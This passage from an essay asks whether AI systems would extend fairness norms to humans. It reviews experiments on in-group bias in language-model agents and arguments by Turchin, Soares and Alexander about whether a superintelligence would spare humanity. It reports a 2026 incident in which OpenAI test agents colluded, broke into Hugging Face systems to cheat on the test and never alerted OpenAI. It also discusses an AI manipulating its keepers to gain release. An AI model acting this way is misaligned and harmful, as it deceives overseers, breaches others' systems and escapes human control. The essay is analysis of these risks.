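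He also lists the conditions for this to happen. The members must be roughly equal in power, so that they can unite against a bully. They must have something to gain from each other, remember how others behaved, communicate well and be able to stop cheats. They also mustn't be too clever. In his view, a value such as "thou shalt not steal" is a shortcut for creatures that can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. A system with enough computing power might make that calculation instead of relying on the value.

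AI systems may meet most of these conditions better than people do. Millidge suggests that they could pass information directly from one model's internal states to another's, inspect each other for signs of deceit and remember every past betrayal. Humans would meet the conditions badly, because they would be much weaker than the systems, slower to communicate and perhaps of little use to them. His reasons for expecting AI systems to cooperate with each other are therefore also reasons to expect that their cooperation won't include humans.

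Several readers of the talk objected that fairness norms among AI systems might leave humans out. One accepted that machines might develop trust, reputation and even something like affection, but saw no good reason to be confident that any of it would extend to humans. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Millidge seems to recognise the problem, since he makes two proposals that don't rely on competition to protect people. He recommends making as many AI systems as possible share human values, so that they can band together against those that don't, and connecting human brains to computers so that people aren't left "sitting on the sidelines".

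Another reader distinguished between caring about a friend and following a rule of thumb that friendship is useful. People drop rules of thumb quickly, as a child stops asking his parents for lifts once he can drive. Binmore explains kindness to outsiders partly as a leftover habit, and a system that frequently recalculated the value of its habits would keep fewer of them. The five permanent dependants of the insurance pool also relied on being hard to identify, but systems with perfect records could identify them with almost no effort. Humans might therefore receive less kindness from AI than animals have received through human habit and imprecision.

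### Norms learned from human text and training

Premise 5 covers only norms that AI systems form to insure one another. Today's AI systems acquired their norms through training, in which developers train large language models on enormous amounts of human writing and then train them further to be helpful and to avoid harm. A model that refuses to help someone poison a neighbour does so because of this training, not to protect itself from being poisoned, so premise 5 doesn't apply to its refusal.

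It is less clear what a model learns about humans from human writing. It might learn either of two rules that Caviola and colleagues found among adults, "humans first" or "one's own kind first". A human writer following either rule would favour humans, but an AI following the second would favour other AI systems.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted Tajfel's study of schoolboys for 64 AI agents, which they told to act as students at the same school. In one version, they divided the agents at random into two groups. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. Each agent then chose one of 13 ways to allocate points between two students. The seventh option treated both equally. When only one student belonged to the agent's own group, lower-numbered options favoured that student.

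The researchers used three families of payoffs, which differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained. In the one-for-one family, for example, the seventh option gave 12 points to each student, and the fourth gave 15 to the insider and 9 to the outsider. The table shows the agents' average choice when dividing points between an insider and an outsider.

| Outsider's loss per point gained by insider | Outsiders are AI agents | Outsiders described as human | Described as human, but agents believe otherwise |
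|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
| ½ | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

Agents in all three families favoured their own group over other agents, and did so most when this harmed the outsider least. When they thought the outsiders were human, the bias disappeared, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those they made between two members of the same group. Over repeated trials, the bias against other agents grew, while agents facing outsiders they thought were human became more even-handed.

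The last column comes from runs in which the researchers gave the agents a lasting false belief that the supposed humans weren't human. The bias then returned, and in two of the three families it was stronger than the bias against other agents. Wang and colleagues describe this as the effect of uncertainty about who is human. But the agents were given reasons to believe the opposite of what the task told them, so the effect of ordinary doubt is less clear. A safeguard that kept unverified claims about identity out of the agents' records removed the bias again.

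These results are the opposite of what we would expect from premise 5. If insurance explained the agents' fairness, an agent would have more reason to be fair to another agent than to a human, and a human would be safer when mistaken for an agent. In the experiment, humans were safer when the agents recognised them as human. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a special norm about humans that holds back a general bias against outsiders. This seems plausible, and it suggests that the models have learned something closer to "humans first" than to "one's own kind first", although treating humans equally is a weaker commitment than putting them first.

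But these agents gave up nothing by being fair. Each agent divided points between two others and kept none, and no real person gained or lost. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that preventing agents from keeping points can produce much of the bias in such experiments. Chen placed agents in small societies, usually of eight, with two arbitrarily named groups. The agents played ten rounds of sharing points and then made a series of single decisions. When agents could not keep any points, one model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave its own group 6.2 points more out of ten because of the group's name alone. When it could keep points, the difference fell to 1.8. Across the twelve models that had shown a large effect of the group's name, the median difference fell from about 6 points to about 2.

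Others' past behaviour influenced the agents much more once they had something to lose. After ten rounds in which each group favoured its own members, favouritism rose by 3.5 to 8 points in most of the models. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. If an agent's record showed its group sharing equally, its favouritism fell almost to zero. If the record showed its group favouring the other side, the agent did the same, and this held for all fifteen OpenAI models in the study. Some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points evenly almost every time after a real history, but Astra responded strongly to an invented history of division.

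Chen's societies included no humans, so we can't tell from the results whether agents would copy each other's neglect of humans as readily as they copied favouritism. If they would, the norms that developers give AI systems might not last long in a community where other systems ignored those norms. By the same process, agents joining a community that treated humans well would learn to do the same. In either case, imitation could spread a norm among systems that had no insurance motive for it.

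Other experiments compare human and AI partners more directly, but they measure influence rather than sharing. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave twelve models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4 percent when they were labelled as AI assistants, and 11.8 percent when they were labelled as humans. The rate for humans was not significantly different from the unlabelled rate. The models followed members of an arbitrary rival group only 4.2 percent of the time.

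The models trusted AI peers slightly more but didn't treat humans like an ordinary outgroup. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may have made humans an exception. They also mention that the models may simply have assumed the unlabelled participants were human. Most of the differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

Humans could lose out even if no AI system reasons in terms of groups. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues reported that language models choosing between two descriptions, for example of products for sale, tended to pick the one written by a language model, and did so more often than human judges. The models may simply favor the style that their own training produced. But if AI systems come to choose suppliers or job applicants, people who write for themselves could be at a disadvantage without any norm that excludes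 them.

Norms can also arise among models without anyone designing them. In another study from 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired models and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. No model could see what the whole population was doing, yet the population settled on a shared name. This resembles Sugden's drivers at the crossroads more than Binmore's hungry foragers, because every model gained from matching the others and none had to give up anything for another in need.

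### Agents that helped each other in July 2026

An accident let researchers study AI agents cooperating outside an experiment about cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work separately on a test of hacking skill. Some of their tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

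The agents developed rules for working together within days. They marked who was responsible for shared equipment, and used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep others from interfering with it. They also traded favours. In one case, an agent offered to keep a process running for another if the other did the same, apparently so that the work would survive if either crashed. This is very close to mutual insurance, since neither agent knew which would fail. But it was one of only a few trades that Wijk and colleagues noticed among more than 70,000 messages and files.

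In an insurance pool, lucky members help unlucky ones, but in much of the other cooperation the unlucky agents gave up what little they had left. Agents that could no longer succeed at their own tasks, or had nearly used up their budgets, came under pressure to take risks for everyone else. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These agents had no future need to insure against, so their willingness to help must have come from something else, perhaps a general disposition to help acquired in training.

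Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents behaved like a tribe, with their own norms, ideals and institutions. The word "tribe" may overstate the evidence, because models trained on human writing can reproduce how people talk when they organise themselves into groups. The agents could have been imitating a community without having the needs that hold one together. The rules still affected what the agents did, wherever those rules came from.

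Those rules gave humans little protection. Many agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined because their peers were doing it. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, over 90 percent took part. According to Axios, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. This counts against relying on norms from training alone, because the agents had presumably learned that breaking into a company's computers is wrong, but followed the other agents anyway.

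In a few cases agents showed restraint towards people. When one proposed using its stolen access to contact a real person, another vetoed the idea as "social engineering", and the first obeyed. Another agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's equipment because of the ethical risks, though it went on using its access. Neither agent could have expected to need the same consideration from humans in return. Their restraint seems most likely to have come from training. Agents had developed the veto rule to manage their own work, but here it also enforced a norm that protected a human. It protected the person because one agent objected, much as people who care about dogs can make others treat dogs well.

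The agents left humans out of their cooperation because they were trying to get a good score and OpenAI's test and Hugging Face's security stood in their way, not because they had worked out that they could never become human. The incident shows that AI systems can quickly form working norms that disregard humans, which is part of what premise 5 predicts, but it doesn't show that the limits of insurance were the cause.

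### How one could test for insurance among AI systems

In the experiments by Wang, Chen, Soffer and their colleagues, no agent ever fell into need, so none could give help and later receive it when its own luck changed. These studies can show what models carry over from training and how quickly they copy each other, but they can't show whether norms that arise from this kind of mutual insurance would leave humans out.

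A suitable experiment would give each agent a budget of computing time and make it lose most of that budget at random in, say, one round out of five. Agents could give each other part of what they had left, which would worsen their own results, and would remember who had helped. Some of the recipients would be people who suffered losses equally often but never had anything to give. In half of the runs, each agent would face a small chance of permanently becoming as needy as these people and as unable to repay. If agents gave more to the people in those runs, the agents' own risk would explain the increase, since the people would be equally unable to repay in all runs.

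Researchers would also have to separate sharing as insurance from behavior the models had already learned, since an agent that shares with a human in the first round may only be doing what it was trained to do. Results would be more informative after thousands of games in which the agents were rewarded only for their own success. Premise 5 would have direct support if the agents kept helping each other but gradually stopped helping people whose position they could never occupy. If they kept helping those people too, even when nobody punished them for refusing, norms from training would be more durable than the argument assumes.

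## Whether AI systems that may meet stronger ones have reason to spare the weak

The main attempt to bring humans back under a norm that AI systems would accept as insurance relies on the risk that those systems will meet stronger ones. An AI system could become the weaker party, even though it cannot become human. Somebody may build a more powerful system next year, or one may already exist near another star. A rule that the strong spare the weak would give AI systems some insurance against this, and it might protect humans too.

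Seneca advised masters to treat their inferiors as they would want their own betters to treat them. The British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines more intelligent than people, usually gets the credit for a modern version called the "meta-golden rule". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge repeated the rule in a 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence, in words very close to Seneca's. Vinge could not find where Good had published it and remembered only hearing of it in the 1960s. He added that most of his friends didn't believe in the rule, because it is hard to say what the strong would gain from it.

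Some writers have assumed that sparing the weak brings a reward. *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, describes the "Ethical Equations" that Murray Leinster invented for a 1945 story. In the story, they prove mathematically that anyone who does an alien a good turn will eventually receive an equal reward. *Alien Axiology* raises the question of what would stop a more intelligent species from dominating one that dominates others. But a species that spares every weaker one may have nothing to protect it from a stronger one either. The possibility of meeting stronger parties gives an AI a self-interested reason to spare the weak only if doing so makes those parties more likely to spare it.

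### Letters to future AI systems

Several people have addressed this argument to the AI systems they hope to influence. In *Message to any future AI*, Turchin (2017) collected about forty reasons for an AI to preserve humanity, whatever its goals. He expected any AI trying to improve itself to read what people had written about AI, and estimated that publishing the text had raised humanity's chances of survival by something like 1 percent. A later version, *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), mainly addresses unfriendly systems, since a benevolent one may not need to read it.

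Turchin built on Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal. Nelson promised that if people ever created a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the rogue AIs they might have created instead, and switch off any that destroyed humanity in the simulation. A real rogue AI could then never be sure that it was not in a simulation run by a stronger party.

In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published an appeal to superintelligence, and Chakrabarti (2025) rewrote it. In his version, he warns the AI that powerful extraterrestrials may judge it by how it treated humans. He argues that even a small chance of meeting them would justify giving humans the relatively small resources they need.

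### When sparing humans would pay

Suppose that sparing humans costs an AI a share *k* of its resources. Let *s* be the chance that it later meets a stronger AI, and *L* the share of its resources it would lose if the stronger one showed no mercy. Let *q* be the amount by which having spared the weak raises the chance that the stronger AI will spare it. An AI that cares only about its own resources, and values each unit of them equally, will spare humans only if

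*k* ≤ *s* × *q* × *L*.

If *k* is 0.001, *s* is 0.1 and *L* is 0.5, then *q* must be at least 0.02. The AI's treatment of humans has to raise its own chance of being shown mercy by at least two percentage points.

Turchin makes a similar calculation for an AI that gives up much less. He argues that it could devote a millionth of its resources to benevolence and expect this to improve its chances of survival by more than a millionth. With *s* and *L* as before, *q* would then need to be only one in 50,000. People could live very well on that millionth. An AI that controlled a galaxy would leave them the energy of about 100,000 stars.

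How much an AI gives up by sparing humans depends on when it does so. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the whole solar system would lose very little by leaving the planet alone. An AI still confined to Earth would give up far more. If *k* were 0.1, sparing humans would not be worthwhile even if it guaranteed mercy later, because *s* × *L* is only 0.05. Turchin considers an AI most dangerous at roughly this stage, when it has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. Competitors are pressing it, people may try to switch it off, and it may want the materials in human bodies.

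### The AI at the top

An AI that knows it is the strongest has no reason of this kind to spare anyone, and this can remove the reason for weaker AIs too. Suppose ten AIs know exactly how they rank. The second strongest has only the strongest to fear, and knows that the strongest has nothing to gain from rewarding mercy. Its *q* is therefore zero, so it has no such reason to be merciful either. The third strongest can work this out too, and the same reasoning continues down to the tenth.

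Ignorance about rank could prevent this. *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, begins when a newly built AI calculates that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe. It expects an older AI to destroy it, so it simulates one to negotiate a surrender. The simulated AI is frightened too. "I'm the oldest, but I don't believe that I am," it explains, because only one AI can be first and the odds are always against being that one. They agree that whichever is stronger will protect the other's values where this is not too inconvenient, or at least leave it a star system of its own.

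This reasoning works only while an AI remains unsure whether it will meet a stronger one. An AI that explores for a million years without finding an equal will reasonably lower its estimate of *s*. With *k* at 0.001 and *L* at 0.5, it has no reason to spare humans once *s* falls below 0.002, even if sparing them guaranteed that a stronger AI would spare it. Other AIs that expect to meet an AI this confident can't count on its mercy, so they have less reason to spare the weak themselves.

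Turchin answers that an AI can never rule out being inside a simulation, perhaps with further simulations above it, so it can never be certain that it is at the top. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a superintelligence could tell whether it was in a simulation. Reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people could build, he argues, so the AI could check by attempting calculations too large for a simulation to run. He also asks why anyone running a simulation would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, the production of molecular corkscrews.

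A stronger AI may also give up much more by sparing another AI than by sparing humans. If the weaker AI has a tenth as much as the stronger one, robbing it would add 10 percent to the stronger one's resources. With *s* at 0.1 and *L* at 0.5, keeping the rule can never be worth more than 5 percent, so the stronger AI will rob it. If the weaker AI has only a thousandth as much, the stronger one gives up as little by sparing it as it did by sparing humans in the first example.

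This kind of insurance is therefore most stable between very unequal parties, whereas Hume thought rules of justice needed rough equality. This favors humans, who would have little worth taking. But the insurance is less valuable to the AIs, because it is least reliable against rivals that are only somewhat stronger. Near equals may still spare each other because they fear retaliation, but that fear gives them no reason to spare humans.

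### What a stronger AI could learn

A stronger AI can reward a weaker one for mercy only if it learns of that mercy. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it will learn how the weaker AI treated others and, if it does, a 10 percent chance that this will change its decision. Then *q* is 0.05, which is enough in the first example. But if only one in five of the stronger AIs that would change their decision thinks the weaker AI should have spared humans, *q* falls to 0.01, which is too low.

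Chakrabarti suggests that aliens could know about humans from the radio signals that have been leaving Earth for decades, or might be watching the planet now. He thinks they may also be able to tell whether the humans they meet are survivors of the original civilisation or recent copies. The radio signals have not travelled far, since a broadcast from 1950 has reached only the stars within about 76 light years. An AI that destroyed humanity would also have plenty of time to remove the evidence. It might find it harder to hide its memory and programming from a much stronger system that wanted to inspect them.

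It is less clear what the stronger AI would conclude. Chakrabarti treats mercy towards humans as a sign of trustworthiness, but if mercy requires almost no sacrifice, a treacherous AI will show it too, so it is a poor sign. Destroying humans would reveal more, because an AI that did so when it could have spared them with almost no sacrifice must be unusually ruthless or careless. Since *q* measures the difference between the two cases, it could be large even if strong AIs only punished destruction and did not reward mercy. But a stronger AI looking for a reliable partner might care mainly about broken agreements, and the weaker AI may never have made one with humans.

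*q* could even be negative, if stronger beings disapproved of what the AI had preserved. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, proposes that powerful beings elsewhere may already have norms, and that people have moral and prudential reasons to build AI that conforms to them. He warns that caring only about the human species, or insisting that human norms must prevail, may be objectionable and unwise. Such norms might protect humans, but the strength of the beings who hold them does not guarantee this.

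*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a follow-up to Bostrom's proposal, calls for better support for its assumptions. It also reports early tests in which current language models kept returning to a human-centred outlook even when researchers gave them written principles that favoured a different one. Models like these might favour humans whatever stronger beings preferred, but they would do so because of their training.

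### Whether humans count among the weak

AI systems could narrow the rule to cover only each other, as a reader of Alexander's story pointed out. He suggested that an AI might do best by making peace with every AI it meets while conquering any species that has not yet built one, to prevent new competitors. He called this the "market collusion" theory of AI.

*The Demiurge's Older Brother* tries to deal with this possibility by having the older AI seek protection for biological species as well. The older AI could never have existed if another AI had first wiped out its creators, so it vows to destroy any AI that would have done so. The younger one objects that an AI that already exists gains nothing by carrying out such a threat.

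The older AI replies with a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she can see that he will pay her when they arrive. Once in town, he has nothing to gain by paying. But if he were someone who would refuse, he would still be in the desert. The older AI likewise intends to act as though its existence depended on what it does now.

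The reader was not persuaded, because any AI thinking about this already exists and nothing it does can undo its creation. The vow to punish could also be dangerous to keep, since an AI that had conquered many species might have grown stronger than the one trying to punish it.

Even if all AIs accepted the agreement, it would protect humans better from alien AIs than from their own. Its purpose is to let each species survive until it has built an AI, and humans who have built one have already served that purpose. They might build another, but their first AI would probably see that as a threat.

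Chakrabarti's argument applies better to humans. An AI that spreads through space will have to create other AIs to act for it. No message travels faster than light, so it can't closely supervise the distant ones. Their goals may drift, and some may become able to harm it. By sparing the humans who made it, the AI would help establish a norm that creations do not eliminate their creators.

On this description, humans and the AI can occupy the same position, that of a creator whose creation has overtaken it. The problem of observation also shrinks, since the AI's creations could inherit its records. This seems the most promising way to bring humans back under insurance, but an AI could instead try to build loyalty into its creations directly, which might protect it better than setting a good example. Its creations could also adopt a narrower rule that spares only creators who are themselves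 AIs. Chakrabarti admits in a note that his ideas about norms come from short-lived humans who resemble each other, and probably would not apply to an AI without significant modification.

### Choosing as if one did not yet know one's strength

All these arguments require the AI to meet a stronger one, or at least to think it might. Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018) describes a version that requires no contact between the AIs. He posted it on April Fools' Day so that he could say he was joking. The argument depends on an unusual theory of rational choice, which he introduces with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging.

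God, whose predictions are always right, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he will give you $1,000,000 only if he predicts that you would have paid him $5 had it landed heads. It lands heads, and he asks for the $5. Most people would refuse, because the million is no longer available and paying would only lose them $5.

Someone who could decide before the toss would choose differently. A policy of paying loses $5 half the time and gains $1,000,000 the other half, for an average gain of $499,997.50. A policy of refusing gains nothing. Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its own case, and follows that policy even after learning that it will lose this time. An updateless agent therefore pays the $5, even though it knows the coin landed heads.

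This would solve the problem that Binmore tried to solve with his story about kin. An updateless Adam does not need to pretend that he might be Eve, because he would not use the knowledge that he is Adam to favour himself.

Alexander himself makes the connection with Rawls. He imagines a poor man telling a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. The poor man says he had resolved to be generous if he were the rich one, provided he could predict that the other would have done the same for him. A rich man who would pay in the counterfactual mugging may agree to help. Alexander admits ignoring some complications, such as whether the poor man can really predict anyone's thoughts, and whether he made his resolution before he knew he was poor.

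Superintelligent AIs might be much better at predicting each other. Alexander calls it *acausal trade* when two agents who cannot communicate each simulate the other, find terms both would accept, and carry out their own side. He imagines AIs across many universes agreeing in this way to pursue a mixture of all their goals. Strong AIs could give extra weight to the goals of weak ones, because they would want the same treatment if they had turned out weak.

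Suppose a fair coin decides which of two AIs gets 99 units of resources and which gets 1. If the strong one always takes everything, each AI has an even chance of getting 100 or nothing. If the strong one always spares the weak one, each has an even chance of getting 99 or 1. Both policies average 50, so an AI that values every unit equally has no preference between them. If an AI's success rises only with the square root of its resources, its average success is 5 under the first policy and about 5.5 under the second, so it prefers the policy of sparing the weak one. A reader of *The Demiurge's Older Brother* made the related point that an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would rather have a 50.001 percent chance of filling the universe with them than fill half of it for certain.

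Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on Alexander's essay, objects that an AI that considers only what its actions cause may never become updateless, because it will use its current way of choosing to decide how to change itself. The page also objects that it is unclear which situation counts as the one before anybody knew their place. It cites two writers who reasoned from behind a veil of ignorance and reached conflicting conclusions about how much weight the distant future deserves.

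It is also unclear which agents belong behind the veil. If every individual counts, those that reproduce fastest get the largest share. If each universe is represented by one superintelligence, some of these will never have had any chance of being strong. Barry found the same difficulty in Richards's talk of what is fortuitous, and it matters a great deal to humans. An AI that looks back to a time before it knew how strong it would be may find that it could have been a weaker AI, but to find that it could have been human, it would have to look back to before it knew what kind of thing it was.

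One commenter on Soares's argument quoted a passage about whether an agent should go back to its first coherent thoughts, to ignorance of its own values, or even to ignorance of basic arithmetic. Going back far enough would put an AI in something like Rawls's original position. The commenter hoped that a fully developed version of the theory would go back that far, though he thought the idea might be crazy. No argument so far shows that a superintelligence would have to do it. An AI that still knew its own values would care only about paperclips, or whatever else it wanted, and would spare humans only if doing so served that goal in some other possible world.

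### What humans have to offer

Soares, who helped develop a close relative of updateless decision theory, thinks people are wrong to expect agents that follow such theories to be friendly. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in one box and puts $1,000,000 in another only if it expects you to take the second box alone. Such an agent leaves the $1,000 behind, even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time. But if the predictor fills both boxes whatever it expects, the same agent takes both, because it cooperates only when that gets it more of what it wants.

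Soares argues that humans who have locked up an AI can trade its release for a promise of half the universe only if their decision depends on whether that particular AI will keep its promise. Suppose they study it, guess that there is a 50 percent chance it is honest, and release it because a 25 percent share on average sounds acceptable. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same, and it would have kept the whole universe instead of half. People who understood an AI well enough to tell the difference could probably build one that was good to them without any bargain. Soares expects that in practice the AI would manipulate its keepers, or they would release it because a competitor was close behind.

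The AI might not keep even a promise to leave people a single star system. One system is only about 10<sup>−24</sup> of the resources within reach, so the AI would keep the promise if there were even that small a chance that its release had depended on its honesty. But Soares thinks it could rule out that chance. Doing so would take about as much evidence as someone gets from correctly calling 80 coin tosses in a row, and the AI could study in detail how its keepers had made their decision.

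Humans in other branches of history might have more to offer. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly branches and every branch is real. In some branches, people may build AI that shares their values. They could then make some paperclips for AIs that spared humans in branches where people failed to do so. One commenter compared this to a mutual insurance pact among evolved species.

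Soares doubts that the trade would be worth the trouble. Paperclips take the fewest resources to make in branches that a paperclip-making AI already controls. The survivors would also struggle to work out what goals the AIs in other branches had, since some might prefer giant gold obelisks. He concedes that survivors might buy an asteroid for people in many lost branches if trading were easy enough, but he thinks this is doubtful.

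Humans need not give up much in this trade. Suppose they keep control in 10 percent of branches and AIs with various goals control the rest. In exchange for a millionth of the resources in every branch they lost, humans would have to give up about nine millionths of the resources in the branches they control, if resources were equally useful everywhere. If nine-tenths of what they gave up went to goals that no AI had, they would need to give up ten times as much, which is still less than a ten-thousandth. They would also have to predict which AIs had really spared people, and the AIs would have to predict that humans would keep their side of the trade. Making those predictions seems a more serious obstacle than giving up the resources.

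Another commenter accepted that decision theory won't get humans a large part of the universe, but thought Soares had failed to rule out a tiny one. He thought it fairly likely that an AI indifferent to humans would still spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. With *s* at 0.1 and *L* at 0.5, an AI that could satisfy them with a trillionth would need a *q* of only one in 50 billion, and it is hard to be confident that any consideration is weaker than that.

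But equally slight considerations could count against sparing humans. There may be a one in a billion chance that they will build a dangerous rival, or that a stronger AI will object to them. Turchin considers this problem in connection with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. He replies that the reasons for and against sparing humans do not cancel out, and that an AI could guard against human interference better without killing anyone. That seems plausible for a superintelligence, which could watch people with very few resources, but less plausible for an AI that is still vulnerable and in a hurry.

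A slight reason to spare humans might also protect them less than the word "spare" suggests. Soares thinks an AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who would pay for the scans. The commenter who expected a tiny share for humans thought that hundreds of millions might still die, either in a conflict with the AI or because the AI was racing others and could not risk slowing down. Most of the survivors might then have to choose between being frozen and being killed.
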